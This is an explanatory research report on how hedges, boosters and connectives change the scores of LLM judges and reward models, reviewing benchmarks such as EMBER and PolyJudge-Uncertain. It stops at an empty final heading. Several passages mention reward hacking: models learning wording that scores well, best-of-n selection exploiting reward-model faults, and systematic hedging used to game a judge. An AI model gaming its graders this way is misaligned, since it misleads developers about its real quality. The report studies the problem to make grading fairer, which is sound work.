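# How hedges, emphatic words and connectives shift the scores of LLM judges and reward models

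## What is being measured: markers, graders and a fair score

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce far more text than people can check by hand, so developers use other language models to grade it. An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to grade an answer or to choose between two. A *reward model* is a language model trained on people's preferences to give an answer a numerical score. LLM judges produce many of the benchmark results that companies use to compare their models, and similar systems mark essays and other work by people. Developers use reward models' scores to train new models.

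A writer can add "I think", "certainly" or "therefore" to an answer without changing its content. If the grade changes anyway, rankings shift for reasons unrelated to quality, and a model in training may learn whichever wording scores well. Measuring this effect requires a definition of these words, an account of how the graders work and a standard for a fair grade. Researchers disagree about that standard.

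### Connectives, hedges and boosters

In this report, a *discourse marker* is a word or phrase that organises text or signals the writer's stance without adding a new fact. The term covers connectives, hedges and boosters. The examples below show one short answer to the question of whether water boils at 100 °C on a high mountain, with each kind of marker added in turn.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
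| Plain | Air pressure is lower on a high mountain. Water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Connective | Air pressure is lower on a high mountain. Therefore, water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Hedge | Air pressure is lower on a high mountain. I think water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Booster | Air pressure is lower on a high mountain. Water certainly boils below 100 °C there. |

A connective links statements. A hedge lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, and a booster raises it. In *Metadiscourse*, the linguist Hyland classes connectives (there called transitions) as "interactive" resources, which guide a reader through a text. Hedges and boosters are "interactional" resources, which show the writer's stance towards a claim and towards readers. "Therefore" needs two statements to link, while "I think" and "certainly" can attach to a single claim.

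Connectives also differ, so a result for "therefore" may not carry over to "however". In *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?*, Li, Allein and colleagues (2023) sort them into additive ("and"), adversative ("but"), causal ("because") and sequential ("then"), and acknowledge that other authors classify them differently.

In 240 dissertations by postgraduates at Hong Kong universities, totalling about four million words, Hyland counted 92 hedges, 89 transitions and 34 boosters per 10,000 words. A grader that marks down hedges would therefore penalize one of the most common features of academic prose. Hyland had to read the hits in context because the same word can have different functions. The word "possible" is a hedge in "it is possible that instruction helps", but in "this scale makes it possible to compare results" it states a fact about the scale. Studies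 that count markers with a word list face this problem.

### How an LLM judge grades

Developers set up a judge by writing a prompt. In *pointwise* grading, the judge scores one answer on its own. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must reason step by step, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In *pairwise* grading, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question.

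*Reference-guided* grading adds a reference answer to the prompt, which helps most on factual questions that the judge may get wrong. A well-known template from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tells the judge to compare the assistant's answer with the reference, correct any mistakes, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. References can also be used in pairwise grading, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that they improved judges' performance in both formats.

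According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters where someone needs an absolute score, as in rubric-based grading or feedback to students. The format affects how visible a marker's influence is. On a ten-point scale, a judge can take off one point for "I think". In a pairwise comparison, the same penalty is visible only if it changes the winner, which is most likely when the two answers are close in quality. If a judge can return only "correct" or "incorrect", the marker's influence is visible only when it changes the verdict.

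### How a reward model learns to score

Training a reward model starts from *preference data*: pairs of answers to one prompt, each pair with a label for the answer that a rater preferred. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r. They then fit r to the raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

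P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. When the model scores the rejected answer higher, this quantity is large and so is the adjustment.

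The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means little by itself. Scores can safely be compared among answers to the same prompt, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out. The formula has no separate terms for truth and tone, so if raters chose confident answers more often, for whatever reason, the best fit to their choices may well give confident wording a higher score.

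Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model in training (the *policy*) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, even a small preference for a phrase can add up. In *best-of-n*, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favours, including faults. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tested this with a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and found that the gold score of the chosen answers could eventually fall as n grew.

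Judges and reward models overlap in practice, because an LLM judge can also supply the reward during training. *OPD Before RL* (2026), for example, uses a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. A judge's bias toward certain phrasings can then shape the trained model, just as a reward model's bias can.

### The effect of a marker

The basic measurement is a subtraction. Take an answer, add a marker, change nothing else, and have the grader score both versions:

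effect of the marker = score(answer with marker) − score(same answer without it)

Two texts that differ only in the feature under test form a *minimal pair*. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between their scores into a probability that one beats the other. If two answers would otherwise score equally and a hedge lowers the score of one by one point, the hedged answer should win about 27% of the time. An average effect near zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect, since increases on some questions can cancel decreases on others.

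Minimal pairs rarely differ only in the marker being tested. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares "The answer is …" with a version that opens "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". That opening expresses doubt but also adds seven words, and the extra length may affect the score too. Adding "certainly" is a cleaner test because it adds only one word.

### When a marker carries information

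The subtraction shows whether a score moved, but not whether it should have. A hedge adds no fact about boiling water, but it may indicate how sure the writer is. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives "I don't know" as wording for a model that has no leading guess, and "I think" or "I believe" for one whose best guess has a decent chance of being wrong (OpenAI, 2025). If a model follows that guidance, its hedged answers will be wrong more often than its plain ones. A grader that cannot check the fact would then be right to treat "I think" as a sign that the answer may be wrong. A grader with a reliable reference answer does not need that sign, because it has better evidence.

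Some hedges also read as refusals. One answer in the EMBER benchmark, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor and a character. A judge that takes the opening literally may record no answer. The effect on the score depends on the scoring scheme. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models with a reward of +1 for a correct response, 0 for an uncertain one and −1 for an incorrect one. A grader that mistook hedged answers for uncertain responses would lower the reward for a right answer from +1 to 0 and raise the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to 0.

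That second possibility gives developers a reason to penalise hedges on purpose, because a model that attaches "possibly" to everything makes few claims that anyone can mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length. Each hedge beyond that number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges leave about 61% of it. The stated purpose is to stop models from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. A lower score for a hedged text may therefore be intentional.

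Connectives can also carry meaning. "Paris is the capital of France and therefore its largest city" joins two true statements, but the sentence is faulty because the second doesn't follow from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* article explains that a speaker who uses "therefore" implies, without stating it, that the second claim follows from the first. A grader that marks the sentence down is responding to a real error, so a fair test of "therefore" must use the word only where the inference holds.

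### Three standards for a fair grader

*Invariance*, the strictest rule, requires that the marker change nothing. EMBER uses this standard and defines an ideal judge as one whose accuracy stays the same when someone adds a hedge or a booster. OpenAI's Model Spec applies the same principle to names in an example where a proof must receive the same score whether the student is Mike or Maria. The analogy is imperfect because a hedge, unlike a student's name, can be evidence about the answer being graded.

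*Ordering* allows the score to move, within limits. Fein and colleagues propose it for reward models that are capable of the task in question:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Needless doubt makes a right answer a little less useful to the reader, while doubt about a wrong answer at least puts the reader on guard. OpenAI had already published a similar ranking in the October 2025 Model Spec, but that ranking places "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one, and it allows no ties. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention the ranking.

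*Calibration*, in general, is the match between expressed confidence and how often the answer is right. As a standard for graders, it means rewarding confidence only when the answer is correct, and preferring the more doubtful wording when the answer is wrong. There is an exact version for models that state their confidence as a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers rewards of the form

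R = λc − S(q, c)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, λ is the bonus for being right, and S is a penalty for misjudged confidence. The paper proves that stating one's true chance of being right earns the highest expected reward if and only if S is a *proper scoring rule*. The best known is the Brier score, (q − c)². If a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, its average Brier penalty is 0.40 when it claims certainty and 0.24 when it states 60% confidence.

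With λ set to 1, the Brier version also preserves the ordering. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.84 at 60%; a wrong one earns −0.36 at 60% and −1 at full confidence. Words are harder to score than numbers because "I think" has no agreed percentage.

Suppose a judge gives the plain answer about boiling water 8 out of 10 and the hedged version 7. The one-point gap is bias under the invariance standard, but the ordering standard permits it and the calibration standard requires some such gap. Whether the judge meets the ordering and calibration standards also depends on how it scores a wrong answer, such as the claim that water boils *above* 100 °C on the mountain. The table gives invented scores for four judges.

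| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain | Invariance | Ordering | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | fail | pass | pass |
| C | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | fail | fail | fail |
| D | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | fail | fail | pass |

Judge A satisfies the ordering only because the formula allows ties, and it would fail OpenAI's stricter ranking. Judge D rewards confidence in correct answers but penalizes hedges so heavily that a hedged correct answer scores below a hedged wrong one. An experiment that adds hedges only to correct answers cannot distinguish Judge B from Judge C, although B's scoring is sensible by two of the standards and C's by none.

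The right standard depends on the grader's job. Invariance is easy to defend for a judge that only checks whether a response is correct against a reference answer. It is a poor target for a reward model that shapes how a chatbot talks to people, because it does not reward the chatbot for expressing doubt. A lower score for a hedged right answer therefore may or may not indicate bias. A grader that lowers the score of a wrong answer because it is hedged fails all three standards.

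## Controlled experiments on LLM judges

Two benchmarks measure how hedges affect LLM judges by adding them to answers whose correctness is known. On EMBER, a hedge made some judges far more likely to reject a correct answer. On PolyJudge-Uncertain, a later benchmark with simpler answers and milder hedges, hedging made almost no difference when the judge graded one answer at a time. But when the same judge compared two correct answers, the hedged one never won. The different hedges and grading formats probably explain much of this conflict, though nobody has separated their effects in a single experiment.

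### EMBER: hedged answers to factual questions

The larger part of EMBER, the benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, consists of 2,000 answers to trivia and web-search questions. GPT-4 wrote half and Microsoft's Bing chatbot the rest, and human annotators had already marked each answer right or wrong. The EMBER team had GPT-4o produce two more versions of every answer, one with a hedge and one with a booster. They took the 20 most frequent phrases of each kind from an earlier study of language models' output, and used the more common ones more often. They checked the new versions by hand and adjusted about 2% of them.

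Each judge received a question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and had to say whether the chatbot's answer was correct, "Yes" or "No". The five judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

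| Judge | Right, plain | Right, booster | Right, hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedges lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance of correct answers by 47 points and GPT-4o's by 19. For the other three judges, the drop was between 3 and about 5 points. Boosters lowered acceptance by nearly 5 points for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and by less than 2 for the rest.

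The paper's main table appears to swap GPT-4-turbo's figures for correct and wrong answers. It shows this judge accepting more correct answers when they contained hedges (88.5% against 86.5%), and the text treats this as an exception to the general pattern. But the appendix splits the same results by question set, and combining the two sets gives a fall from 91.7% to 88.5% for correct answers. The main table lists those two numbers under wrong answers. With the figures swapped back, as in the table above, hedges lowered acceptance of correct answers for all five judges.

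EMBER's second measure is the *verdict switch rate*, the share of items on which a marker changes the judge's verdict in either direction. When GPT-4o judged correct GPT-4 answers with hedges, the rate was 19.8%. The verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect" on 19.4% of items and from "incorrect" to "correct" on 0.4%. The hedges therefore shifted GPT-4o's verdicts almost entirely toward "incorrect" rather than just making them more erratic.

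All five judges also accepted fewer *wrong* answers when those answers contained a hedge. They treated a hedge as a reason to answer "No", whether or not the answer matched the reference. This fails all three standards for a fair grader, even though it makes the judges look more accurate on wrong answers.

To see how this affects a benchmark score, suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to grade 1,000 answers from GPT-4, 84.4% of which are correct.

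- In the plain version, GPT-4o accepts 92.7% of the 844 right answers (about 782) and 17.9% of the 156 wrong ones (about 28). The reported score is 81%.
- In the hedged version, it accepts 73.7% of the right answers (about 622) and 11.4% of the wrong ones (about 18). The reported score is 64%.

Adding hedges lowers the score by 17 points, even though the answers contain the same facts. In the plain version, the judge rejects 62 right answers and accepts 28 wrong ones, so its errors partly cancel out in the score. In the hedged version, it rejects 222 right answers and accepts only 18 wrong ones.

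The size of the penalty also depended on which system wrote the answers. On correct answers from the Bing chatbot, GPT-4o's penalty for hedges was 6.6 points, about a third of its penalty on GPT-4's answers, and Llama-3-8B's was 26 points instead of 47. The phrases came from the same list, so a single figure for "GPT-4o's hedging penalty" would be misleading.

### EMBER: choosing between two responses

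The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote the correct response by rewording a reference response, and put a subtle error in the incorrect one. Each response could be plain, hedged or boosted, which gives nine combinations. The judge had to pick the correct response without a reference answer, and could not call a tie. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges often favour whichever response comes first.

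The table shows how often each judge picked the correct response in four of the nine combinations.

| Judge | Both plain | Hedge on the correct one | Booster on the correct one | Hedge on the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 94.9% |
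| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% |

A hedge on the correct response lowered accuracy for every judge, by 5 points for GPT-4o and by 30 for Llama-3-8B, which then picked the wrong response more often than the right one. Boosters also lowered accuracy, but by less. Nor did they help a wrong response against a hedged correct one. GPT-4o picked the hedged correct response 88.3% of the time when the wrong response was plain and 90.3% when it was boosted. So in this experiment the judges preferred plain wording to boosters and boosters to hedges, whereas a simple preference for confidence would have put boosters first.

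When both responses contained a hedge, the effects largely cancelled out on average, but individual choices still changed. Llama-3-8B changed its choice on 22.1% of pairs while its accuracy moved by only 1.9 points, so hedging both responses would look harmless if accuracy were the only measure.

In EMBER's pairs, one response is always right and the other wrong, whereas in ordinary model comparisons both may be right or both wrong. The EMBER team therefore also compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, using Llama-3-70B as the judge. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons without markers, but only 22.8% when hedges were added to its answers alone. The experimenters added these hedges without regard to what GPT-4o was unsure about, so a model that hedged only its doubtful answers would probably lose less often.

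Llama-3-70B was a judge in all three tests. A hedge led to a drop of 3 points when the model checked one of GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, 16.5 points when it chose between a right and a wrong response, and 36 points when it compared two chatbots whose answers were often similar in quality. The wording mattered more when the judge had less else to base its decision on. Neither adding a warning about the markers to the prompt nor having the judge reason step by step removed the problem.

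### The same answers with human graders

Hedges may simply make an answer worse, in which case people would mark it down too. EMBER tested this by having nine proficient English speakers grade answers to 100 of the factual questions against the reference. A different group of three graded each version of the answers (plain, boosted or hedged). Their verdicts agreed with the established labels 87.3% of the time for both plain and boosted answers, and 87.0% for hedged answers.

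With three graders and 100 answers per version, the plain and hedged versions differ by one verdict in 300. A sample this size could easily miss a real penalty of 3 points, and because different people graded each version, a strict group could also hide an effect. But the test would be very unlikely to miss a penalty as large as the 19 points that GPT-4o showed on GPT-4's correct answers. The human graders agreed less about the hedged answers, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for the plain ones. Hedges may have made some verdicts harder without pushing them in one direction.

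People also had more detailed guidance than the judges, including a page of instructions that asked whether the candidate answer matched the reference. With that task, they could ignore an opening such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and assess the answer that followed. The result applies to checking facts against an answer key. People choosing the answer they like better may well react differently to doubt, and reward models learn from such choices.

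### PolyJudge-Uncertain: a penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether EMBER's finding extends to other languages. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a wrong alternative. They produced the right and wrong answers in both an "assertive" and a hedged form, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), which makes 320 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 5,120 items. The assertive form is a direct statement, so it corresponds to the plain version in EMBER. The hedged form adds a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", or its equivalent in the other languages. Fixed sentence templates kept everything else constant. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

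A pilot with 80 items seemed to confirm the EMBER result. The judge accepted 95% of the correct plain answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some templates were at fault, especially unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences that the judge could plausibly misread. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic quality checks and built the full benchmark. The penalty disappeared, and GPT-4o-mini now accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

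The pilot was small, with 80 items drawn from five questions. If it followed the same design as the full benchmark, the judge accepted 12 of 20 correct hedged answers and 19 of 20 correct plain ones. Only five of the hedged answers would have been in Hindi, so bad Hindi could explain at most five of the eight rejections. Datta and Baitalik attribute only "at least part" of the effect to the templates. The full benchmark also had 64 times as many questions, so rerunning the original five with the new templates would show how much of the change came from the repair.

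Even so, the same problem could affect any experiment of this type. A hedge that sounds natural in one sentence can make another ungrammatical or ambiguous, and a judge that marks down the garbled sentence will appear biased against expressions of uncertainty. The few errors that remained in the full benchmark had similarly mundane causes. Seven of the ten mistaken verdicts in pointwise grading came from a question where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon".

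The pairwise results were very different. The judge saw the question, the reference and two answers, and chose the more correct answer or declared a tie. Each row of the table covers 1,280 comparisons.

| The two answers | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

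When both answers were correct, the judge chose the plain one 99.7% of the time, even though it could declare a tie and had accepted nearly all of the same answers in pointwise grading. It chose the plain answer in every English, Hinglish and Bengali comparison and in 98.75% of the Hindi ones. When the more confident answer was wrong and the other was correct, the judge chose the wrong one only twice. Datta and Baitalik conclude that directness worked as a tie-breaker and almost never overrode the facts.

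When both answers are correct, this tie-breaker is a bias only under the invariance standard. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the judge prefers direct answers because they look more like the short reference answers in the prompt. When both answers were wrong, the judge usually declared a tie, but in the 146 cases where it did choose, it picked the more confident answer 79% of the time, which violates all three standards.

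### Why the benchmarks disagree

In pointwise grading, EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain gave their judges nearly the same task of checking one answer to a factual question against a reference. A hedge caused GPT-4o to reject an additional 19% of GPT-4's correct answers, but caused GPT-4o-mini to reject almost no additional correct answers.

The most likely reason is the wording of the hedges. PolyJudge-Uncertain uses mild phrases such as "I think" and "probably", neither of which is on EMBER's list. Many of the phrases on that list sound like refusals, and four of them make up 27% of EMBER's hedges: "I cannot say for certain", "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "I cannot say with absolute certainty". Another 10% are "seems unlikely" and "not be entirely accurate", which cast doubt on the answer. A judge that treats "It seems unlikely, but the answer is Paris" as a denial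 is arguably correct.

Rejecting about seven in ten of the correct answers with refusal-like hedges, and judging all the others normally, would be enough to produce GPT-4o's 19-point loss. Llama-3-8B's 47-point loss can't be explained this way. It is larger than the 37% of hedges that sound like refusals or denials, so milder phrases such as "I'm not sure" must also have lowered its score. Counting verdict switches separately for each phrase would test this explanation directly.

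Both benchmarks provided a reference answer in pointwise grading, so it cannot explain the difference there. A reference may matter more in the pairwise tests. GPT-4o-mini had one and almost never chose an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged correct one. EMBER's judges had none, and they lost between 5 and 30 points when the correct response was hedged. But EMBER's wrong responses contain subtle errors that GPT-4o wrote to be convincing, while PolyJudge-Uncertain inserts a wrong name or number into a short sentence, so the reference may not be the only reason the results differ.

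High accuracy on plain answers does not protect a judge against hedges. In EMBER, GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's correct answers to trivia questions in their plain form, compared with 86.0% for web-search questions. Yet with hedges it lost 22 points on the trivia questions and 16 on the others. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with losses of 55 and 38 points. PolyJudge-Uncertain also seems to have been very easy, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on it was 99.8%, but EMBER's results are evidence against the idea that easier questions leave less room for wording to matter.

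The remaining explanation is that the benchmarks may conflict because they used different judges. EMBER concludes that larger models are more robust, which would make it odd for GPT-4o-mini to resist hedges better than GPT-4o did. But EMBER's pointwise results don't follow model size closely, since hedges hurt GPT-4o's performance far more than that of GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-3-70B. No judge appears in the results of both benchmarks. Running GPT-4o-mini on EMBER, or GPT-4o on PolyJudge-Uncertain, would be a simple way to find out how much of the conflict comes from the choice of judge.

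### Pairwise grading and small differences

In PolyJudge-Uncertain, one judge ignored hedges in pointwise grading but relied on them in comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast for confident tone in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in an authoritative and assertive tone, and had the judge grade the pair again. The rewritten answer won in 35.5% of cases on average in pairwise grading, compared with 9.0% when the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

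These rewrites changed far more than a marker, because OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer and stronger model, rephrased whole answers by older chatbots and may have improved them in other ways. Tripathi and colleagues also tried wordier versions and more flattering versions, and each of these also reversed about 35% of pairwise choices. Three different styles are unlikely to have the same effect by chance, so part of the 35% may come from having o3-mini rewrite the text at all. The gap between the two grading formats is more informative, because both formats used the same rewritten answers.

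A second experiment in the same paper helps explain that gap. The judges assessed pairs of answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie for only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option. A judge that rarely declares a tie between equally good answers can only choose between them by style.

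Pairwise grading also picks up real differences in quality that pointwise grading misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better but GPT-5, scoring each separately on a 100-point scale, had given both the same score. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it preferred one 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Switching to pointwise grading therefore reduces the influence of a hedge partly by making the judge less sensitive in general.

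### Newer judges

The closest tests on more recent judges use different materials from EMBER's. One of them, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested three judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question came with a wrong answer in emphatic language ("It is an indisputable fact that...") and a correct answer meant to sound uncertain. The judges had no reference answer and could not declare a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

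These results fit the finding from PolyJudge-Uncertain that confident wording seldom outweighs factual accuracy, at least when the judge has learned the relevant facts. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the same answers without markers, so the effect of the wording is unknown. The models may also have been trained on this public benchmark. The paper's only example of a "hedged" answer, which begins "Nothing in particular happens", contains no hedge.

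The results are more worrying for pointwise grading of longer texts. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models reviewed the versions one at a time and rated them from 1 to 10, and all six gave the confident versions the higher average score.

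| Reviewer | Confident version scores higher | Cautious version scores higher | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

Most of the average differences are under half a point, but they can change whether a paper near the cut-off is accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures are 15.1% and 10.1%. Many of these changes in Gemini's decisions are probably noise, because its scores for the same text had a standard deviation of 1.24 points across runs, compared with 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

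These reviews show that grading answers one at a time doesn't solve the problem when the judge has a ten-point scale and no answer key, although PolyJudge-Uncertain might suggest that it does. The lower scores are harder to call an error here, though, because caution in a research paper can signal weaker evidence.

The rewriting may also have changed some of the claims. In a sample passage, a method that works "while preserving" the content of a paper becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. On an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and boosters before running the check, the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935, so the markers accounted for a good part of the difference.

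To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, they made targeted edits to the papers and repeated the reviews with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to the confident versions significantly lowered the scores from all three models. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably raise scores. As in EMBER, hedges lowered scores more, and more consistently, than boosters raised them.

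*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found a similar imbalance with other kinds of edits. Negative edits lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations, while positive ones, such as added signs of prestige or authority, barely changed them. The positive edits still had no measurable effect after a stricter prompt lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, which suggests that the imbalance wasn't due to good answers already scoring near the top of the scale.

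## Experiments on reward models and the human preferences behind them

Developers can tell an LLM judge to ignore tone, but a reward model takes no grading instructions, so its scores depend on what it learned in training. The reward models that researchers have tested penalise hedges heavily, and some usually rank an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. The human choices used to train one of these models also favour unhedged answers, but far more weakly. Other experiments suggest that tone sways people most when they cannot easily check an answer.

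### Scores for plain, boosted and hedged openings

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses built from 30 templates that chat models often produce, such as "I think it's". In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the same kinds of openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

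| Opening | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Booster | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 9.5% |

If these averages are typical, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that a plain response would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time and a boosted one 96% of the time. A boosted response would beat a hedged one 94% of the time.

The reward model did not simply favour whatever sounded most certain. People relied on plain and boosted openings about equally, but the reward model scored them 3.2 points apart, a wider gap than the 2.7 points between boosted and hedged openings. The human figures don't show that people dislike hedges, because someone who looks up an answer after reading "I'm not sure" is using the hedge as intended.

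Two details make the scores hard to apply to ordinary answers. Zhou and colleagues describe the response as the marker itself, so the reward model may have scored openings with no city after them. Many of the hedged templates also express doubt twice, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's". People relied on that opening only 4% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's", so an average over such different phrases is a poor guide to the penalty for a mild hedge.

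### Markers in the preference data

To find the source of the penalty, Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing answers to questions and the other comparing summaries. The third was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, and the fourth was "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". They counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained each kind of marker.

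| Marker | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and boosters were both slightly but significantly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

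That conclusion leaves out that boosters did about as badly as hedges against plain text. The evidence that raters treated the two differently comes mainly from direct comparisons between them, which the boosted texts tended to win.

The preferences were also weak. If "9% less often" means a difference of nine percentage points, plain text won about 54.5% of its comparisons with hedged text. In a Bradley–Terry model, that is a gap of about 0.2 points, but the reward model's gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.9. The preference data can therefore explain the direction of the penalty but not its size. Much of the difference may arise because a hedge is a small part of a long summary but almost the whole of a four-word reply.

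Even the weak preference against hedged texts may be a reaction to their errors rather than their wording. In another part of the study, nine chat models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Their answers were correct 53% of the time when they contained a booster and 32% when they contained a hedge. The hedged texts in the preference data may also have been worse on average. To separate these explanations, raters would have to choose between texts that differ only in the hedge.

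The audit has other limits. Judging by its name, the synthetic dataset may have labels that did not come from people. The counts also cover only 181 expressions, taken from chat models' output, so they miss any other marker. *What's In My Human Feedback?* introduces a method that needs no preset list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool for extracting recurring features from data, to find what raters in seven preference datasets favoured. Applying it to hedges would be a useful check on the audit.

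### A penalty on doubt or a reward for confidence

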